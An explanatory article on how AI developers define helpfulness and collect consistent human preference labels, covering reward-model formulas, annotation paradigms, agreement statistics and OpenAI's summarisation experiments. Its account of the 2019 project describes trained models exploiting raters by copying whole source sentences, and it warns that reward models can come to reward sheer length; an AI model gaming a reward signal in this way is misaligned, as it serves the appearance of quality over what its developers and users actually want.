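# Defining helpfulness and getting consistent human preference labels for AI assistants

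## What raters are asked to compare, and whose judgement a label records

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of human writing. The model can then continue almost any text, but it reproduces the bad patterns in its training data along with the good, and it has not been trained specifically to answer questions well. A further stage, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. In part of this stage, people read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one, and developers train the model to produce answers like those picked. These choices are a useful guide only if the people making them share an idea of what makes an answer helpful and apply it in the same way.

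### From a choice to a trained assistant

A rater is someone a developer or contractor pays to judge model answers. In the simplest task, the rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one of the answers. That choice is recorded as a comparison label. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, which had no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that developers still reduced those graded choices to a win for one answer before training on them. Lambert also explains that developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

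Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train the assistant. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters rank answers by some criterion. If several raters judged the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicted human preference. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers with higher scores. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the assistant directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they depend on the same labels.

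Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. During fitting, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. With many labels for the same pair, the difference approaches the value at which the predicted share of raters preferring A matches the observed share. That value is about 1 if 73 raters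 in 100 prefer A, 2.2 if 90 do, and zero if they split evenly.

A score obtained this way is only relative. Lambert points out that the winning answer was better than the alternative on the screen but need not be correct, and both may have been wrong. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. Human choices do not always fit this pattern. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a set of 2026 course slides, preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, can run in a circle when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

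Human comparisons are one of several training signals in use in 2026. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers without asking a rater. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent turn to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. AI models can also make the pairwise choices, at much lower cost than people. Developers still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and Google (2026), in a July summary of Gemini's training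 data, lists human-preference data among the post-training material. The proportions of human and AI preferences used in the latest models are not public. According to Lambert, no open model's developer has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

### What "more helpful" leaves open

Judging ought to be easiest when the user just wants to know something. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) call this information-seeking dialogue, where a person asks questions and follow-up questions and the assistant aims to answer them. In one of their sample conversations with Sparrow, the assistant they built at DeepMind, the user asks "What do they do up there?" To answer well, Sparrow must work out that "they" are the astronauts on the International Space Station.

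When a user asks for information, a rater can check whether the assistant supplied it. Casual chat has no such clear goal. If somebody mentions a long day, a joke, a sympathetic remark and a change of subject may all be good replies, and which is best depends on the person. Requests for information can still be hard to judge, though. Glaese and colleagues found that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supported a statement, and that some requirements of good behaviour were themselves ambiguous.

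An invented example shows how much remains open even with a plain factual question. A user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A is correct and gives only the explanation: "Starch in the bread recrystallises faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature, and this makes the crumb firm." Answer B gives the same explanation but runs to three paragraphs. It adds that freezing almost halts the process and that warming a stale slice softens it for a while, which are both true and useful to someone with bread to store. It also includes unsourced claims that sourdough never goes stale in the fridge and that chilled bread loses half its vitamins in a day.

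A rater who puts correctness first picks A. A rater who wants to know what to do with the bread may well pick B, despite its unsupported claims. B's length counts against it for a reader in a hurry and in its favour for a curious one, and either answer could be judged clearer. Raters can choose differently even if they agree about every property of the answers. Suppose they all give A five points for correctness and two for completeness, and B three and five. If w is the weight on correctness and 1 − w the weight on completeness, A totals 2 + 3w and B totals 5 − 2w, so A wins whenever w is above 0.6. A rater with a weight of 0.7 will therefore prefer A, and a rater with a weight of 0.5 will prefer B, though both gave the answers the same scores. Adding weights for length and clarity would create more ways for raters to differ.

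The label records none of this reasoning. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the rater prefers an answer that names Paris and adds two facts about the city to one that says only "Paris." The label does not show whether the rater chose the longer answer for its facts or only for the impression of effort. A reward model fitted to many such choices can end up rewarding length itself, and Lambert warns about verbosity bias in preference data.

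### A written standard or the rater's own view

Either the researchers or the raters have to set the weights. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) drew this distinction for labelling tasks in language technology generally, with hate speech as the main example. In prescriptive annotation, the researchers write one standard into the guidelines and the raters apply it, whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, the raters report their own views, so the labels work like a very detailed survey. For the bread question, prescriptive guidelines might require raters to prefer a correct answer to any answer with an unsupported factual claim, while descriptive guidelines might ask them which answer they would rather have received.

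Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach inherently better. Prescriptive labels suit a developer who wants a model to behave in one specified way, and outsiders can read the guidelines and dispute them. But guidelines never cover every case, raters need time and training to apply them, and choosing whose standard to write down may leave minorities out. Descriptive labels preserve the variety of opinion, but they require a defined population and a large number of raters for each item. One toxicity study that the paper cites recruited 641 people to label 15 examples. Röttger and colleagues object to collecting data without choosing either approach, because the resulting labels neither follow one standard consistently nor give an interpretable picture of what people believe.

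They tested the difference with 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Average agreement was 93.7% with the detailed guidelines, 73.9% for the personal question and 72.5% with the short definition. The advantage of the guidelines looks even larger after correcting for chance agreement.

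The most instructive result for helpfulness is that a brief definition did not raise agreement above the level of personal opinion. The posts that divided raters also did not differ systematically between the two groups. Asking raters to choose "the more helpful answer", with a line of explanation, probably has a similar result. The size of the effect may not carry over, because hate speech was a yes-or-no question and judging the quality of an answer involves several trade-offs. The 93.7% agreement shows that raters applied the guidelines consistently, but it is not evidence that the guidelines defined hate speech correctly.

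### Extension, evidence or authority

Coyne asks the more basic question of why a developer should consider a rater's choice at all. He finds three answers in the research literature, mostly implicit.

In the extension model, raters do the labelling that the assistant's designers would do themselves if they had the time. A good label is one the designers would have given, so the designers lose nothing by overruling a label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, because its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

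On the evidence model, a label gives the designers reason to believe something they did not already know. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether sourdough goes stale in the fridge, or about a community's opinions, such as whether most people would find a reply rude. Coyne applies this model to Anthropic's 2022 assistant because its raters largely interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

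The authority model treats a choice as binding because of who made it. The raters are then a kind of "mini-legislature", and their choice can settle a question whether or not it is correct. Coyne concedes that a lone rater has no such authority. The raters must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer must probably consent to be bound. One objection is that the developer hires the raters and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then refrain from controlling them. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but an ordinary rating contract does not create one.

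Each model calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| What the label is | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels; measure agreement |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this output true? | Measure agreement |
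| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels will serve |
| Exercise of authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels will serve |

Prescriptive annotation fits naturally with extension, and descriptive annotation with community views or authority. Evidence about facts fits neither very well, because a rater who looks up the claim about sourdough is neither applying a house standard nor reporting a personal preference.

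Suppose five raters compare the two answers about bread, and three choose A while two choose B. If the designers' guide puts correctness first, the two labels for B are mistakes under the extension model. The designers record a win for A, then talk to the two raters or fix the guide if it misled them. If the raters were asked which answer is factually sounder, the minority is again wrong, but the designers can't dismiss its labels merely because they disagree with them. They have to rely on expertise or on the number of raters who agree. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to rely on the majority. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time.

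If the labels are evidence of what users like, none of the raters is wrong. The three-to-two split is the finding, and recording only a win for A discards it. Under the authority model, the same split is a vote, which may settle the matter without showing that the minority was mistaken. Whether a bare majority should be enough, or a minority should get extra weight, is a moral question.

The interpretation the designers adopt also changes the reward model. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the three-to-two split puts the two scores about 0.4 apart. Fitting it to a single win for A pushes the scores ever further apart, limited only by the rest of the data and the constraints on training. Even the full split doesn't show how strongly the raters felt, since two camps with firm and opposite tastes produce the same 0.4 gap as five people who could hardly choose.

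Projects that mix these models can undermine themselves. If a developer wants a representative panel but drops raters who disagree with the company, the panel loses the independence that gave it authority. Treating labels as an extension of the designers' judgement also usually conflicts with treating them as evidence, unless the designers themselves want to follow the facts or the community. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People may accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

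Coyne also describes a failure he calls fragmentation. When instructions don't make clear whose standard applies, some raters guess at company policy, others use their own judgement, and others imagine what the public would say. He suggests that this may explain part of the low agreement that many projects report. He offers no experiment to support this, though the results for the short-definition group in Röttger and colleagues' study are largely consistent with it.

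Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities and choosing a model for each. Factual accuracy calls for evidence, and questions of political controversy call for authority. Style can follow the designers' wishes, since the product is theirs and there is no factually correct style. Helpfulness falls into more than one of these groups because it includes correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate collections cost more, and developers still have to combine the results when they train one assistant. Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each quality counts, and therefore who should decide whether w is above or below 0.6 in the bread example.

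## How agreement and label noise are measured

After choosing a standard, a developer has to check whether raters apply it consistently. Developers usually measure this with the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same answer. The rate does not separate label noise from legitimate disagreement. Label noise means labels that differ from the rater's own careful judgement or from a careful application of the intended standard. Legitimate disagreement occurs when careful raters want different things or read the prompt differently.

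### Who is compared with whom

Agreement between two raters shows whether people with the same instructions make the same choices. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, calls this replicability. He ranks it above stability (one person's consistency over time) and below accuracy (a match with a trusted standard). Raters can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing, for example if they all pick the longer answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a project that sorted television programmes by violence and pursued high agreement so intently that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement.

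When labels are meant to extend the designers' own judgement, the natural check is how often a rater agrees with a researcher. Employers can also screen raters this way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a procedure in which an expert labels some of the same items as the rater, and the employer requires the rater to match the expert on a minimum share of them. The paper shows that such a threshold is the best rule for an employer who looks only at matches and mismatches. But the expert can be wrong too. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, used 197 human labels as a check. Seven other labellers unanimously contradicted three of those labels, and listening again showed that the seven were right.

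Test-retest consistency is how often the same rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison later. A low figure is hard to attribute to differences in taste, because only one person is involved. A high figure shows that the rater's choices are stable, but they could still be wrong, since a rater can repeat a mistake. The repeat should come late enough that the rater has forgotten the first choice, and it should show the answers in reverse order. Someone who always clicks on the left would score 100% if the order stayed the same, but zero if it were reversed. *Consistency is Key* (2023) observed that researchers in language technology rarely, if ever, report this kind of agreement.

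### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who toss coins will agree on about half of all comparisons. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far real raters exceed what random choices would produce. The best-known version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The counts below come from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), with its two categories replaced by a choice between answers A and B.

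| | Rater 1 picks A | Rater 1 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 picks A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater 2 picks B | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 of the 100 comparisons, so observed agreement is 70%. Rater 1 picks A 30% of the time and rater 2 picks it 40% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of comparisons and both would pick B on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This means the raters achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

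Kappa can fall to around zero when nearly every label is the same, even if annotators almost always agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants apply a user's remembered preference only where it fits the situation. Two annotators checked 400 of the situations, judging among other things whether the user's request was natural and answerable. They agreed on that question 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. One annotator accepted 397 requests and the other 394, and they never rejected the same one. At those acceptance rates, two annotators would agree 97.77% of the time by chance, slightly more often than these two did.

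The same annotators also judged whether the preference applied in each situation. They agreed 99.25% of the time, and kappa was also high, at 0.985, because the two verdicts were about equally common. When asked whether the preference was still valid, both answered yes all 400 times, which left kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one category dominates. AC1 is about 0.98 for the 400 requests. This fairly describes how often the annotators matched, but it is a poor guide to whether they could recognise a bad request, since they never rejected the same one.

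For comparison labels, kappa depends on how researchers code the choice. If they randomise the positions of the answers and record "left" or "right", chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is about twice the agreement rate, minus one. An agreement rate of 72% then gives a kappa of 0.44. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of comparisons between a new model and an old one, and each prefers the new model 90% of the time. Kappa is 0.70 if the choices are coded by position, but coding the same choices by model raises chance agreement to 82% and lowers kappa to 0.17. The lower figure measures how well the raters agree about which comparisons favour the old model.

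Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each comparison, it measures the share of rater pairs that agree. If five raters split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled choices, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's choices separately. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every comparison.

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even when each rater sees only part of the data, so it suits large projects. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a graded scale, a slight preference for A is closer to a slight preference for B than to a strong preference for B. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used alpha for both reasons, because its annotators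 rated the similarity of AI answers from one to five and not all of them saw every pair. Alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning, even though no annotator's repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point.

Researchers often label ranges of these coefficients "fair", "moderate" or "substantial". James notes that the thresholds aren't universally accepted and asks for confidence intervals instead. These intervals can be wide. An agreement rate of 72% measured on 100 comparisons has a 95% interval from about 63% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to two points either way takes about 1,900 comparisons.

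### What to do with ties

Some interfaces let raters call a tie, so researchers must decide how to count ties in the agreement rate. For example, two raters might judge 100 comparisons, both picking a side on 80 and agreeing on 60 of those. On the other 20, one rater picks a side and the other calls a tie.

| Treatment of the 20 ties | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60 / 80 | 75% |
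| Count each as half a match | (60 + 10) / 100 | 70% |
| Count each as a mismatch | 60 / 100 | 60% |

If you count a tie as half a match, you get the result you would expect if the rater who called the tie had been forced to guess. If you drop ties, you assume that the raters would have matched on those 20 comparisons as often as on the rest. That is optimistic, because Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties cluster where two models perform about equally well. Lee drops them anyway, but presents the result as a best case.

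Half-weighting ties can hide disagreement between judges when it is used for win rates. *DiRAFT* (2026), a project that generates synthetic financial transcripts, counted each tie as half a win. The average is then 50% whether two judges pick opposite sides or both call a tie, so it doesn't distinguish complete disagreement from complete agreement. *DiRAFT* therefore kept both judgements for every pair and reported wins, losses and ties separately.

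A developer can avoid the choice by removing the tie button, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls a task without ties strict preference and a task with ties weak preference. Under strict preference, undecided raters have to guess, and their guesses can't be distinguished from other labels in the data. Random choices match half the time with two options and a third of the time with three, so raw agreement rates from the two kinds of task are not comparable.

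### Errors or toss-ups

Suppose two raters match on 72% of forced choices. At least two quite different processes could be responsible.

In an error model, every comparison has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it with probability p. Two raters match when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.83.

In a toss-up model, a share q of comparisons is so obvious that everyone makes the same choice. On the rest, each rater's choice is a coin toss, and two raters match half the time:

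q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.72, which gives q = 0.44.

The models differ over what extra raters can achieve. Let three raters vote, and compare the majority with a researcher who is exactly as accurate as they are. In the error model, the majority is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92.

In the error model, the majority of three votes is right 92% of the time and the researcher 83%. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%. In the toss-up model, they agree on the obvious 44% of pairs and on half of the remaining 56%. That makes 72%, the same as for a single vote, because a majority of random votes is still random. When OpenAI's researchers pooled three votes on pairs of summaries, agreement with their own choices rose from 72% to 77%, close to the error model's 78%.

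Neither model is realistic on its own, since comparisons vary in difficulty. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) states that noise in preference data typically depends on the item, and that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, shows a related pattern. An automated judge scored each attempt, and its verdict matched the human choice 46.7% of the time when the two attempts' scores were less than two points apart and 87.0% when they were more than ten apart.

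One agreement rate can't separate error from ambiguity. More labels on the same comparisons can help, though three are too few if researchers look only at how the votes divide. Whenever pairs of raters match 72% of the time, exactly 58% of three-way votes must be unanimous, whichever model is true. With five votes the predictions come apart:

| Division of five votes | Error model | Toss-up model |
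|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 40% | 48% |
| 4–1 | 41% | 18% |
| 3–2 | 20% | 35% |

The two models' predictions differ even more when there are more votes. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows a pair of summaries that split 22 annotators evenly. The error model would produce such a split about three times in 10,000, and the toss-up model about nine times in 100.

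*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides real five-way votes, in which professional designers chose between AI-generated graphic designs. The votes were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%, so any two designers agreed 57.6% of the time on average. At this rate the error model predicts 4–1 splits on 39% of pairs and the toss-up model on 27%, so the error model is closer to the observed 36.1%. But "error" may be the wrong word for matters of taste, because the votes would look much the same if the designers shared a weak common taste and each departed from it at random.

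Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking for cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts, and the observed rates ran from 6% to 15%. This is evidence against a panel divided among many different orderings, but it doesn't rule out all factions with incompatible tastes, as Zhu and colleagues take it to do. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the larger faction wins every vote and no cycle can appear.

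Asking the same people again is a better way to detect factions. If raters are guessing on the 56% of comparisons that the toss-up model treats as random, they will repeat half of those choices, for an overall test-retest consistency of 72%. Raters with firm but opposite tastes would split the votes in the same way but repeat every choice. Hashimoto and Bernstein helped to develop disagreement deconvolution, which uses estimates of each rater's self-consistency to separate stable opinions from noise. A stable opinion isn't necessarily legitimate, though. A rater who wrongly believes that chilled bread loses half its vitamins in a day will make the same choice next month, so finding the mistake requires checking the facts.

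### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model on comparison labels held out from its training. The model's measured accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it scores the rater's choice higher. When the rater chose the worse answer, scoring the better one higher counts as an error.

Suppose a reward model always identified the better answer. In the error model above it would match a single rater's labels 83% of the time, because the raters are right 83% of the time. In the toss-up model it would match on 72%, since nothing can predict a coin toss. More generally, if a share c of the test labels is right and the reward model is right on a share a of comparisons, with unrelated errors, then

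measured accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c).

With c at 0.83, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores about 77% against the test labels. Improving its true accuracy from 90% to 100% would raise that score by less than seven points. Using the majority of three raters as the test label raises the ceiling to 92% in the error model but leaves it at 72% in the toss-up model. A reward model that scores above the ceiling has probably learned the raters' shared mistakes or been exposed to the test labels.

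A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, though many researchers have assumed that inter-rater agreement is the ceiling. In the error model, two raters match each other on 72% of comparisons, while a perfect judge matches each of them on 83%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators who followed the same underlying rule, then trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of their labels and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the classifier and an annotator, because the classifier had averaged out their random errors. The two simulated annotators were interchangeable, so the result also applies to one person labelling everything twice, and test-retest consistency isn't a ceiling either.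 The classifier's advantage disappeared in further simulations where it didn't have enough of the information the annotators used.

*ReFigBench* may show an automated judge agreeing with humans more often than humans agree with each other. Its judge matched 72.4% of human choices, while human annotators matched each other on 59.1% of the pairs they shared. The comparison is rough because the judge's figure excludes pairs that humans rated as ties and the human figure comes from only 154 pairs.

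Estimating the true ceiling requires an assumption about the noise. This hardly mattered for *TamilEOT*, whose best model scored 86% on test labels that were about 97% accurate, so label quality was not what limited the model. The margin is much smaller for preference data. Zhu and colleagues calculate a ceiling of 76.7% for predicting the majority of their five designers, assuming that an ideal model gets every unanimous and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. They call any score above 78% suspect. If the designers' errors were independent, as the division of votes suggests, each designer would be right about 70% of the time, as would a 3–2 majority, and an ideal model would match the panel on 83% of pairs. Under the toss-up model, the limit would be 58%.

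Zhu and colleagues also report a human benchmark of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But their formula counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority, which raises the figure. Without that vote, and with half credit when the other four split evenly, it falls to about 60%. A small model trained on the designers' choices scored 61.1%, which is well below the published benchmark but about level with the corrected one. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 pairs, so that a model's errors on clear cases can be distinguished from its errors on pairs that divided the panel.

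## OpenAI's summary comparisons: examples, feedback and discussion

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI researchers trained language models on human comparisons of summaries. A summary should be easier to judge than an answer to an open question, because the rater can check it against the original text. But the 2019 raters still rewarded something the researchers didn't want, and the 2020 project was largely an attempt to avoid repeating this.

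### A short brief and outsourced raters

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 model to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The contractor Scale AI supplied the raters, who read each text with four possible outputs and picked the best.

The instructions, a few lines long, described a good summary of a Reddit post as "useful and a good summary in general", accurate on the important points and understandable on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The researchers added about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected comparisons on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as an unmarked test. Freelancers therefore passed mainly by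 matching the trusted raters, and Scale checked only some of the work against the researchers' own labels.

Afterwards, Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on 100 comparisons for each of two tasks. With four options, random choices would match 25% of the time. A researcher and a rater agreed 44% of the time when choosing the most cheerful continuation and 38% of the time for Reddit summaries. Two researchers agreed 62% and 61% of the time, respectively. On the Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time, more often than with the researchers. This would happen if raters shared a standard of their own, but the samples are too small to be sure the difference is real.

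The trained models gave clearer evidence of a mismatch. They had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also attributes the mismatch to haste, since a rater could work very quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

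Training continued while labels came in, and Scale had about 30 minutes to return each one, so the researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had ended. They decided to collect labels in large batches in future.

### Teaching raters the researchers' standard

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with larger models and collected about 65,000 comparisons, this time between two summaries. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. This is the extension model in Coyne's scheme, so agreement with the researchers was the right check. In its own account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI warns that researchers' labels are probably the wrong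 standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. About 80 contractors eventually took part and were paid by the hour. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with them.

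The instructions included a worked example and listed six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Raters were to give "higher weight to the dimensions at the top of the list". The researchers admitted that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and told raters they would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

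A ranking still leaves open how much more one criterion matters than another. In the bread example, putting correctness above completeness means only that w is above 0.5, while answer A wins only if w is above 0.6. Stiennon and colleagues give a real case. A woman wrote on Reddit that she was afraid she would cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, and that she was having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covered both the dresses and the bridal party, but included the false claim that she doubted whether to try dresses on at all. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The list ranks essence above accuracy, which favours A, but it doesn't specify how much inaccuracy is acceptable in exchange for a better overall picture.

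Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". This brought out ambiguities that raters might miss after reading the post, such as who lost the job in "Tom told his brother he had lost his job". Raters then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

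Each comparison usually went to one rater, but about 10% to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show raters the cases where they had differed. Raters could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasional video calls, labelled some comparisons themselves as a check, and dismissed the lowest-performing raters.

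They also watched for drift, a gradual change in the criteria raters applied. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from a baseline model and summaries written by Reddit users. If raters as a group began to favour one source more than before, their standards had probably changed. The preference stayed roughly constant, though this check could miss two raters drifting in opposite directions.

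### How much agreement improved

The table corrects each rate for chance (25% with four options, 50% with two) because the two projects gave raters different numbers of options. The 2020 figures are for pairs of summaries by one small model, whose summaries the researchers had labelled most.

| Who is compared, on Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | Corrected for chance | 2020, better of two | Corrected for chance |
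|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rater and a researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |

Corrected agreement between researchers hardly changed, so the task probably hadn't become much easier. Agreement between raters and researchers roughly tripled. The correction doesn't make choosing among four options fully equivalent to choosing between two, and the 2020 rates exclude comparisons where either person had no preference. Still, the format alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

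The 77% probably overstates how well raters matched the researchers. If both groups had independently judged the same comparisons, agreement between them could not have exceeded about 71%, given 69% among raters and 73% among researchers. Sampling error may explain some of the gap. The researchers may also have labelled easier comparisons than those in the shared pool, or comparisons from better raters. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate agreement between raters and researchers at 73%, or 0.46 after correction for chance, which is far above the 2019 level.

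The study can't show which part of the procedure produced the gain, because the researchers changed the instructions, training, pay, schedule and feedback together and never tested the effect of removing any one of them. Selection must have contributed too, because raters who disagreed too often with the researchers during training didn't stay.

Agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a baseline model's summary with one by a Reddit user. Raters similarly agreed with each other on 71% of pairs from the larger model before reinforcement learning and 60% afterwards, although the second figure has a standard error of six points. If agreement falls as a model improves, that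 doesn't necessarily mean the raters have become careless.

### Pooling votes and discarding labels

Across the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Pooling three votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This fits the error model and not the toss-up model, so most of the disagreement behaved like independent mistakes. The same was true of pairs from the small model, where pooling at least three votes raised agreement from 78% to 84%, as the error model predicts for three votes.

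As with the graphic designers' votes, though, the outvoted raters may have had different tastes rather than made mistakes. Pooling would then reflect the majority's taste, which is what a developer wants if the researchers share that taste.

Despite the gain, the researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. On that trend, using three labels to cover three comparisons instead of one would add about 1.7 points. Stiennon and colleagues didn't test whether collecting three labels per comparison on fewer comparisons would have added more.

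The OpenAI researchers tried removing doubtful labels, but this generally made the reward model worse. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which the rater's labels would match the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. Labels below this threshold were less useful for training than those above it, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

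The researchers don't explain why, but a weak label still carries some information. A label with a 70% chance of being right provides about 0.12 bits of information about which summary is better, less than a quarter of the 0.53 bits from a label with a 90% chance. If the errors in weak labels are random, they tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. On the trend above, discarding half the data would also lower accuracy by about 1.1 points, and the cleaner labels would have to make up that loss before producing any net gain.

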